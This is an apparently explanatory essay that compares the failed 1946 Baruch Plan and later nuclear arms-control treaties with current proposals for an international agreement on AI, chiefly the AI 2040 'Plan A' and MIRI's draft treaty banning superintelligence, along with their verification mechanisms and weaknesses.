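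- The two powers' interests in Europe and Asia conflict less.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by a preventive attack or by coercion.

The last item had advocates at the time. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. This would have been international control only in a loose sense.

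When a plan's failure is overdetermined, removing one obstacle still leaves it likely to fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Stalin's ambition, American reluctance and the quarrel over Europe each had an 80 per cent chance of preventing a treaty, independently of one another. The chance of a treaty would then have been 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Removing one obstacle would have raised it to 4 per cent, and removing two would have raised it to 20 per cent. The wording on the veto was a smaller obstacle than any of these, so a diplomat who perfected it in 1946 would barely have improved the chance of a treaty.

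The obstacles were not really independent, though. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the structural problems, such as inspection and the order of stages, tended to cause the muddled policymaking and the weak support on both sides. If several obstacles have a common source, removing it can help far more than the multiplication suggests, while addressing its effects one at a time helps even less. The most likely common source in 1946 was that the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. That made the stages lopsided, gave Stalin a reason to hurry, and gave American officials something they were unwilling to lose.

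Of the three disputes, the one over the veto looks mainly like an expression of distrust, since the veto would have mattered little if a great power had broken the treaty. The order of concessions was a real difficulty, but negotiators could have worked on it and mostly did not. The dispute over inspection comes closest to being an independent cause of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to Moscow to threaten the Soviet state's existence. Two well-meaning governments would have faced much the same problem.

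One case can't show which of these causes mattered most. Stalin, the American nuclear monopoly and the dispute over Germany were all present in 1946, so historians can't compare the negotiation with one in which any of them was missing. They can show from documents that a cause contributed to the failure, but not that removing it would have changed the result. Later negotiations provide some comparison, because Stalin died in 1953 and the American and Soviet arsenals became roughly equal around 1970. But by then much else had changed, including the aim of the talks.

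### Would the Acheson-Lilienthal version have done better?

In his memoirs, Acheson called some of the provisions Baruch added "almost certain to wreck any possibility of Russian acceptance". People who share this view usually imagine the United States offering the consultants' March report unchanged, or Henry Stimson's earlier proposal of September 1945. Stimson wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs and put the existing ones under seal if the Soviet Union and Britain would stop too. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) quotes his reasoning that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Truman said he agreed, but his position soon shifted.

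Without the clauses on punishment, the negotiators would have had no reason to spend the autumn debating the veto. But the March version already called for the uranium survey and foreign ownership, and it set no date for American disarmament. The New York Review of Books essay, which blames Baruch more than most accounts do, concedes that even this version "would have been hard to sell" to Stalin.

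The consultants' plan might also have been hard to sell to Truman. A historian quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory says Truman never really supported giving up the stockpile and sharing its secrets. He wanted guarantees, and the plan offered only warning.

The March version would therefore probably have failed too, but its failure would have been more useful. Gromyko would have had to argue about inspectors and ownership from the first week, and the Soviet offer of June 1947 might have come a year earlier, when fewer people in Washington had given up. Stimson's approach differed more from what was tried because it began with a halt in American production. Lindsay doubted that such a halt would have moved the Russians, but he was judging from one conversation a year after Stimson's suggestion.

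### What the later agreements gave up

Governments eventually reached nuclear agreements that included inspections, but none attempted the complete nuclear disarmament that the Baruch Plan had proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons under these agreements, so a few hidden bombs mattered much less than they would have in a disarmed world. By the late 1980s there were more than 60,000 warheads, and another 20 would not have changed the balance between the superpowers.

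| | What inspectors or satellites see | Who gives up what | Who can block a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International Atomic Energy Agency (1957)** | Plants and material that governments submit | Nobody gives up bombs | Agency's board decides by majority; veto applies in the Security Council |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | All declared nuclear material in states without the bomb | Those states renounce it at once; five others promise to negotiate | The same |
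| **Strategic arms agreement (1972)** | Missile launchers, photographed from orbit | Both sides stop adding launchers | No authority; either side may leave |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987)** | Listed bases, destruction sites, one factory gate on each side | Both destroy a whole class of missiles within three years | No authority; either side may leave |

### The agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

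The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a speech that Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 with little uranium, and it never owned the industry as the Atomic Development Authority would have. Its main job became inspecting plants that governments had agreed to open to it, by checking records and measuring stocks. This was fairly close to what Gromyko had offered ten years earlier and the Western majority had rejected as inadequate.

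The majority's objections turned out to be well founded. Molotov himself warned the Americans in 1954 that spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs, as the consultants had argued in 1946. Canada gave India a research reactor on little more than a promise to use it peacefully, and in 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection compulsory for most of the world. It divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a bomb before 1967, and everyone else. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the agency inspect all their peaceful nuclear work. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

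The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the inspection dispute by exempting the countries that already had nuclear weapons, so Soviet and American bomb plants stayed closed to inspectors. In 1967, Lyndon Johnson responded to complaints that this was unfair to countries like West Germany by offering to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect American civilian plants. This was a small concession, since the weapons plants remained exempt.

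The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the order of concessions by making the imbalance permanent. Most countries renounced the bomb immediately, while the five nuclear-weapon states set no date for giving up theirs. Wallace had attacked the American plan for the same imbalance in 1946. Over a hundred governments nevertheless signed, because many of them could not expect to build a bomb, were protected by an ally's, or cared mostly about whether their neighbours would get one. The bargain still causes resentment. Williams counted 27,000 nuclear weapons in the world in 2005, and there are about 12,000 today, 56 years after the promise to negotiate disarmament took effect.

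Judged by how few countries have the bomb, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well. John Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, and nine do now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had warned of this danger in 1946 when it considered a treaty that relied on promises.

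Inspection failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at a site that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been visiting regularly. The IAEA had checked the material that Iraq declared and had little right to look elsewhere. In 1997 its members approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which covers uranium mines as well as plants and allows visits at short notice. It is voluntary, and about 140 states apply it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends a similar course for AI, starting with an incomplete system that governments can easily improve when they get the chance. Iraq supports this approach but also shows its risk, because governments strengthened inspections only after the existing system had missed a weapons programme.

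The agency handles punishment much as Molotov proposed in December 1946. No government can veto an inspection or a finding by the agency's board, but the board can only report a serious violation to the Security Council, where the five permanent members keep their vetoes. The Council has sometimes acted, as when it put sanctions on Iran from 2006. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Neither had asked the Council to authorise the attack. Acheson and Wallace had expected something like this, with the strongest governments deciding for themselves how to respond to a public finding.

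### Counting from orbit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced their first agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each government would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide anything from them. A joint commission would discuss complaints.

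SALT I avoided the inspection problem by limiting only missile launchers, which cameras could see, and not warheads. At the time of the talks, American Heritage warned that missiles carrying several warheads would make it impossible to know how many weapons the other side had. Both countries built thousands of additional warheads while observing the freeze on launchers. SALT II, in 1979, partly addressed this by counting every missile of a given type as if it carried the largest number of warheads ever tested on that type. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both sides largely kept to it for several years.

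The satellites caught violations, including a large radar that American analysts found under construction in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. No one had the power to punish the violation, and the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left to build missile defences.

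A treaty can also lack both inspections and satellite monitoring to replace them. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no verification protocol, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that this allowed cases of non-compliance. In the largest case, the Soviet government kept a huge secret germ weapons programme running for almost twenty years after signing.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

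The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, finally put American inspectors inside the Soviet Union. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, then sent teams to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah.

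Banning the whole class of missiles made inspection easier, because any such missile found after the deadline was a violation. The consultants had hoped a ban on national uranium mines would make inspection easier too.

The treaty also set a schedule, which nobody had done in 1946. Both sides had to reduce their missiles to an equal low ceiling within 29 months and to zero within three years. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States, which suggests that governments can accept an unequal exchange if they know when it will end and what they will have afterwards.

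The negotiators still limited what inspectors could see. The Americans had originally demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. When Gorbachev's government said it would agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and in August 1987 the United States dropped the demand. Eisenhower had had the same worry in 1955. Inspectors went only to places on the agreed lists, and each country could remove and keep a missile's nuclear warheads before destroying the missile. The treaty abolished one way of delivering bombs, but both countries still had many others.

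The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

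## The AI 2040 proposal: a US-China agreement with open research

The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, released *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026, five months after New START expired. *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China let auditors into each other's data centres and publish all their AI research. It presents this agreement, called Plan A, as a year-by-year story. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it, with more than a dozen supplements on how the parts would work. In the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, a race between AI companies ended in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently.

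The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It does not expect governments to carry out the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. In the story, without an agreement, AI systems would be doing all AI research by themselves in 2030. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would follow soon after.

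ITmedia's *A US-China Agreement Is Needed to Avoid AI-Driven Ruin* (2026, in Japanese) gives the proposal's main dates. In 2029 the US and China agree to pause development of new models, though existing ones stay in use. By 2030 most countries have joined a Consortium to manage AI together. Its members let AI improve gradually to the level of top human experts by 2035 and hold it there until 2039. From 2040 they allow superintelligence, provided researchers can by then make AI reliably honest and verify that it is.

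The AI 2040 proposal compares its US-China agreement with four alternatives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists them as sabotaging Chinese projects to gain time, using up the American lead to proceed cautiously, racing ahead, and shutting everything down.

### Counting the chips

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants built their scheme on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. Plan A relies on advanced AI chips in much the same way. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the US and Chinese governments would get control of the chips.

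The two governments would begin with new chips. A few companies design these and a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China, or places that depend on one or the other. Both governments would order the makers to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories. They would then locate existing chips, most of which are in data centres the size of small cities, and trace the rest through sales records. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors would check the other's monitoring equipment.

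Alexander reports that the supplement on covert projects estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Kokotajlo gave a similar figure, about 99 per cent of computing power, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Both numbers are the authors' own estimates.

An undeclared data centre would be a violation whatever its owner was doing there. The 1946 consultants wanted a ban on national uranium mines to work the same way, so that inspectors would not have to judge intent.

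The missing 1.5 per cent of chips matters less than a few hidden bombs would have under the Baruch Plan, because the declared data centres keep running very capable AI and a secret project starts far behind. If the declared stock doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to about 0.05 per cent in five years. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly design better ones.

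But a fixed number of chips can do more as methods improve, and under Plan A the best methods would be public.

### Publishing the research

AI 2040 proposes "total research transparency", which would require AI companies to show the world how they train their models and what they have discovered. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method early, and a government would find it hard to train secret loyalties into a model. Buteau, who describes the plan as a policy blueprint written as a future history, adds that a company has less reason to hoard discoveries if its rivals can all read them.

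Publishing research also weakens Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off, because an auditor in a Chinese or American data centre cannot steal an algorithm that is already public. The auditor could still learn what the armed forces and intelligence services run there. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) includes access to military-linked sites among the questions that a shared fear of AI does not settle.

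An inspector would also learn where the chips are. The uranium survey proposed in 1946 could have served as a target list, which was one reason for Moscow to refuse it. Under Plan A, both governments deliberately hand over such a list, because the agreement depends on each being able to destroy the other's chips. Of the three disputes of 1946, Plan A comes closest to resolving the one over inspection, because it makes the research public and much of the remaining exposure mutual.

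Ordinary users' privacy would also be at risk, which was hardly an issue with uranium. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a blogger's critique, points out that governments would have physical access to the traffic inside the data centres, so if most work and much private life runs through AI, they could read nearly all of it. The scenario includes services that keep no record of what people type, but according to the critique, the full guarantee covers computing power equal to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, out of a permitted total of more than 100 billion.

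Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how companies trained it and how governments regulated it. He added that Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on releasing further advanced models for anyone to run. This concession suggests that governments could drop the harshest parts and keep the inspection system. But they could as easily drop the privacy protections, which the critic's original post had called "completely detachable" because nothing in the agreement enforces them.

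A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the opposite objection to open research, complaining that the plan does nothing to slow dangerous research and contrasting its openness with the secrecy that governments imposed on nuclear scientists. The problem arises in the scenario itself when a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release. AI 2040 acknowledges that the published result would be a huge gift to any secret project.

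### Who gives up what, and when

Alexander's account of the chips and ITmedia's dates together give roughly this sequence.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause on new models (2029)** | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up by its own efforts | Yes, by resuming training |
| **Joint control of new chips** | Its own say over who gets the best chips | Its independent supply | Yes, though rebuilding separate supply chains takes time |
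| **Existing chips located and moved to audited sites** | Secrecy about its data centres | The same | Partly; each side keeps what it has learned |
| **All research published (from about 2030)** | Its lead in methods | Its own methods | No |
| **Newest chips placed within the rival's reach** | The safety of its most valuable machines | The same | Only by moving or replacing them |
| **Shared ceiling on capability (2030–39)** | Freedom to go ahead alone | The same | Yes, but the rival can respond |

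Both governments take most of these steps at the same time and in similar form, so neither has to wait years for the other to do its part, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

Verification may still have a gap at the start of the agreement. Alexander says the monitoring equipment for the data centres needs another one to two years of development. If governments started that work only when they signed in 2029, the pause would depend on cruder checks until 2030 or 2031. Vyshinsky's 1948 offer had the same weakness. The obvious remedy is to build the equipment before negotiations begin, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations trying to do this.

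The publication of research is harder to fix. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* points out that total transparency is roughly the opposite of protecting research from hackers, and that it can't be reversed. The ore survey proposed in 1946 would also have been irreversible, but the Soviet Union would have made that sacrifice. This time the United States would sacrifice more, because it is ahead and has more to publish. Governments could reduce the risk by publishing in instalments, starting with older research and tying each release to the number of Chinese sites under audit. This would help only if each instalment gave away little of the US lead, and a few key ideas may account for much of that lead.

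Plan A's open research is meant to let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Zaidi and Dafoe include equal forces among their distant counterfactuals for 1946, and Plan A aims to create that equality by agreement. The nearest equivalent in 1946 would have been for the United States to publish the design of the bomb.

The United States and China would also have to work constantly to stay equal. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If they began at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years (a yearly ratio of 2.5 to 2, or 1.25, compounded ten times), and the United States could overpower China without breaking any rule about AI. In the scenario, governments therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor, and they adjust each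 side's share of the world's robots, so by this stage they are bargaining over most of the economy.

### Why the leader would sign

China's motive is easier to explain, because in the scenario it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. The critic doubts that Beijing sees it this way, since China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots and trails in AI by perhaps eight months. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for China signing would be much weaker if it caught up or did not think a gap of a few months mattered. He thought the United States would then have more reason to want the deal, because the side falling behind generally does.

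He is probably right about that, but the other party would also have to agree. Friedman argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are also the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Yishan and Prakash, two commentators whom Zvi cites, also expect China to refuse permanent inferiority, and Prakash expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there are no terms that both countries would sign. Zvi grants that finding such terms would be difficult at best, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until circumstances forced them.

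The leading companies may resist too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post that he expected companies to dislike the demands for openness, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027'* (2026), a Croatian news report.

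AI 2040 argues that the lead is worth very little. Its authors do not expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, to slow down alone for safety, or to keep control of a superintelligence once it has one. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 per cent, according to ITmedia. A president who believed this would see the agreement as trading a small advantage in a disastrous race for a much better chance of survival, while one who didn't would see it as giving away the country's best technology. In a comment that Zvi reprints, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said he would side with the plan's detractors if he were sure that AI was an ordinary technology, but would be closer to its authors if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030, since he thought their plan naive but every other option more so. He did not know which was true.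 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that its own treaty, which would halt work towards superintelligence altogether, also gives up the American lead.

The precedent is discouraging because the Truman administration would not set a date for giving up the bomb, even though Bush and Conant had correctly predicted that the American monopoly would be short. Knowing that an advantage is temporary does not make a government willing to give it up, and may make the government want to use it while it can.

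Alexander acknowledges that the scenario makes the American government wise "by narrative fiat" and requires only the other governments to behave believably. Semafor's *View* (2026) compared the result to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Assuming a wise American government is a reasonable way to test the rest of the plan, but it means that in Plan A the United States has already decided to give up its advantage. Whether it would commit itself to doing so was the hardest part of the 1946 dispute over sequence.

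### Mutually assured compute destruction

The penalty for breaking the agreement is the loss of one's chips. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other but would be destroyed in return. "Compute" means the chips and processing that train and run AI. If one government raced to build superintelligence, the other could destroy its data centres, but would expect to lose its own. Some governments might threaten such sabotage without any treaty, but under Plan A they would agree to be vulnerable to it.

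They would do this largely through geography. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026), a sympathetic critique, explains that each side's newest computers would stand on territory the other can reach. For example, in the scenario China builds data centres in Canada. Kyle Corbitt, another of the commentators Zvi quotes, could not see Canadian voters agreeing to thousands of these in 2030, especially if the pitch was that Canada is "a soft target for the US".

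The threat also addresses researcher Tom Davidson's worry about "dry tinder". A ceiling on capability does not stop the world from building chips, so a huge stock accumulates that nobody may fully use. If the agreement collapsed, whoever held those chips could jump ahead very fast. Destroying the chips would remove the danger along with most of the benefit.

Buterin saw an advantage in how indiscriminate this is. A government that could switch off only its enemies' computers would be very powerful, but a "global compute winter" would also hurt the government that caused it.

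For the same reason it is a hard threat to carry out. Suppose a government believes there is a probability p that a suspected violation will end in a disaster costing it L, and that destroying the chips on both sides would cost it C. If destruction would prevent the disaster, it should act only when

pL > C, or p > C/L

In an example with invented values, L stays at 100 and C is 10 early on, when AI does a modest share of the work. The government would then act if it thought disaster more than 10 per cent likely. By 2035, AI does about 85 per cent of all labour, according to ITmedia's summary of the scenario. If C has risen to 60 by then, the government would act only if it thought disaster more than 60 per cent likely. So the threat covers fewer violations as the economy comes to depend on AI. The violator also has more to lose, but this restrains it only if it believes that its rival will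 act.

Acheson had the same objection to Baruch's penalties, which would have meant a world war if imposed on the Soviet Union. Destroying chips might kill far fewer people than a war, which makes the threat somewhat more believable, but it would still be far too drastic a response to an auditor being refused entry.

The critic of the deal pointed out to Kokotajlo that governments might also use the lever for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did, China could gain by wrecking both. Either side might also worry about the other having an erratic leader.

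### Who decides that a country has cheated

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that each country would regulate its own companies and all the countries would verify compliance, with no single global regulator. Other governments would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

The scenario's continual-learning episode, set in 2031, shows how this would work. Chinese regulators consider the new method acceptable, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Over time, countries in the scenario ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation weighted by its "bargaining clout".

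The critic considers the proposed agreement incomplete because it details how the two governments could ruin each other but has no procedure for settling disputes before they do. He expects both to hesitate to sign on those terms. He doubts the omission is an oversight, since any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries had the deciding vote, at least one of the two would object. The Soviet Union objected to majority votes for this reason in 1946.

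Kokotajlo answered that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had chosen well. He said he would accept a better institution if somebody designed one. He argued that, in the meantime, openness and the mutual threat would significantly improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in each case.

That didn't satisfy the critic, who pointed to a difference from nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows the other can see them. With AI, the alarm might be a judgment that something dangerous had begun, made by experts who often disagree.

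His objection is strong, but it does not apply equally to every violation. Inspectors can report an undeclared data centre as a fact, just as they could an illegal mine. Whether continual learning is too dangerous to allow is a matter of judgement, as most of the important disputes inside the licensed data centres would be. Baruch tried to avoid such disputes by having the treaty name the offences, but nobody can do this for training methods that do not exist yet.

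Plan A therefore leaves the veto question to a telephone call between two presidents instead of the Security Council. There is no binding vote and so no formal veto, but the 2031 ban would have failed if Xi had refused, and the Americans would then have had to tolerate the method or threaten the chips. Acheson and Wallace thought enforcement against a great power would work this way whatever the treaty said, while Baruch would have called it only a warning system.

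Someone must also be willing to act on a warning, and *What Plan A Cannot Verify* identifies the conduct of leaders as the weak point. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, stood for years after American analysts found it.

### How long it might last

According to Friedman, the authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance that the agreement collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. If that risk is spread evenly, it is a little over 6 per cent a year, so an agreement signed in 2029 would have about an even chance of reaching 2040 intact. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the roughly 52 per cent chance of avoiding collapse or serious damage gives a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it intact for a decade. These estimates may change, since Timewell, a Japanese company, notes on its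 blog changes to the plan as late as 23 September 2026.

AI 2040 proposes that AI keep advancing during the agreement because the agreement is expected to decay. Alexander cites New START and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. Governments should therefore use the time to make AI safe enough for the next stage before the agreement ends. He adds that a secret project might eventually succeed, and that better hardware may one day let small laboratories train dangerous systems, at which point auditing large data centres would no longer help. In the scenario, cheating later becomes less dangerous because dependable lie detection makes a dishonest leader easier to catch. The agreement would be most fragile in its first years, before that technology exists.

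The ceiling might also fail even if everybody obeyed the rules. A commenter on Zvi's post doubted that millions of AI systems could work at the level of top human experts for years without somebody producing a superintelligence. AI 2040 proposes, among other precautions, that the Consortium release only models that are bad at AI research. A model good enough to do most of the world's engineering but bad at AI research would need a very selective handicap. This precaution closely resembles denaturing, which worked much better for uranium than for plutonium, and nobody yet knows which of the two AI resembles.

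Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a full halt, doubts that the plan would work as written, for a related reason. He expects people who use AI to help make AI safe to reach wrong answers and carry on. But he does not consider this problem fatal, because, as he told Zvi's readers, the attempt might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to shut the work down.

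Ryan Greenblatt, one of the co-authors, agrees that Plan A is unlikely to happen. He defends it because he thinks a partial version, with verification and very strong transparency, would still achieve a lot and could grow into a better version. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be familiar by then, whereas Lilienthal's consultants had about two months to write their plan.

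## Proposals to ban superintelligence or place it under one authority

Plan A would let AI improve within a shared limit until 2040. Some researchers and campaigners would prefer that governments stop the work altogether or let a single international laboratory do it. A ban would rely on inspectors, which Lilienthal's consultants rejected as a way to control uranium. The single laboratory is the closest equivalent in AI policy to the Atomic Development Authority the consultants proposed. It has lost support since 2024, when ControlAI, a campaign group, included it in a detailed plan.

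### The limits in MIRI's draft

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published the most complete text of a proposed ban. It is a draft treaty with fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and they call its numbers best guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), released in May, keeps the same numbers.

The draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It also limits who may hold chips without supervision, counting them in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

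| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| **Further training of a finished model, including any older than the treaty** | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| **Medium-sized training** | Above 10²² FLOP | Owner reports code and data first; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| **Small training** | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
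| **Holding chips** | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Owner registers them and keeps them at a monitored site, within 120 days |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in the world in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computing power to train. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and had released the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall released weights, so the draft lets people keep using existing models and forbids only large changes to them. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

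The 16-chip figure follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do medium-sized training unobserved, but forbidden training would be very slow.

That calculation holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would require governments to lower the threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The draft's figure reflects the methods of mid-2025. The draft would let the treaty's officials lower the threshold, but the May 2026 summary still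 gives 16.

A reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought someone could build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in roughly a day. Since no government could enforce a limit that low, he wanted a plan that did not need one. Scher and colleagues largely concede the point, saying the agreement would fail if a new kind of AI succeeded with far fewer chips. If the reader is right, no treaty based on counting chips would work, and both this agreement and Plan A would fail.

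### Restricting research

Limits on chips become less effective as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, better chip-making, and better chip designs. An international office would classify some of this work as prohibited, and governments would then have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. AI 2040 would instead have companies publish much the same discoveries that this draft would suppress.

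One precedent they offer is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which ended atomic cooperation with Britain. It made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Member governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few key researchers. They counted 2,708 names on six companies' technical papers and announcements, and from that estimated that the leading companies have around 5,000 research staff. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main conferences and roughly a million working for the relevant chip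 companies.

The 1946 consultants rejected a very similar system because its inspectors would have had to judge intent. The draft avoids that problem for training by treating any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the trainer wanted. The consultants' plan would have treated a national uranium mine in much the same way, as a violation regardless of its purpose. The problem remains for research, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one, and an official would have to decide whether the research was allowed. I think the research restrictions are the weakest part of the draft, but the rest of it depends on them because of the threefold yearly improvement.

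### What inspectors would see

A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to open its code and all its training data to the treaty's Coalition Technical Body, whose staff could read the material on the premises but not take it away. In data centres, the staff might install cameras and power meters, station inspectors, and rerun samples of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. The body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on its own analysis.

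Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies to military sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres. They propose more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. They add that other members might find this unfair, but the bigger difficulty is that a government planning to cheat would do it at these sites. American and Chinese spies would have to find out whatever the inspectors could not see there.

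The draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot yet verify, and inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. It cites an estimate that secure monitoring devices inside the chips would take two to five years to develop. The shutdown rule would protect both governments during that wait. Vyshinsky's 1948 offer would have left the ban in force during such a delay with nobody able to check it, a gap that troubled the negotiators of the 1940s. At the start, however, the rule could mean shutting down a great deal of ordinary business.

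### What leaders would still give up

Nobody has a superintelligence, so a ban would not require any government to give up a finished weapon. The United States and China would make the same promise on the same day. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb, and that imbalance did most to make the stages of the Baruch Plan lopsided. Scher and colleagues cite the existing ban on blinding laser weapons as an example of governments outlawing a weapon early. But no army depended on blinding lasers, while governments and companies already depend on the chips and models that lead towards superintelligence.

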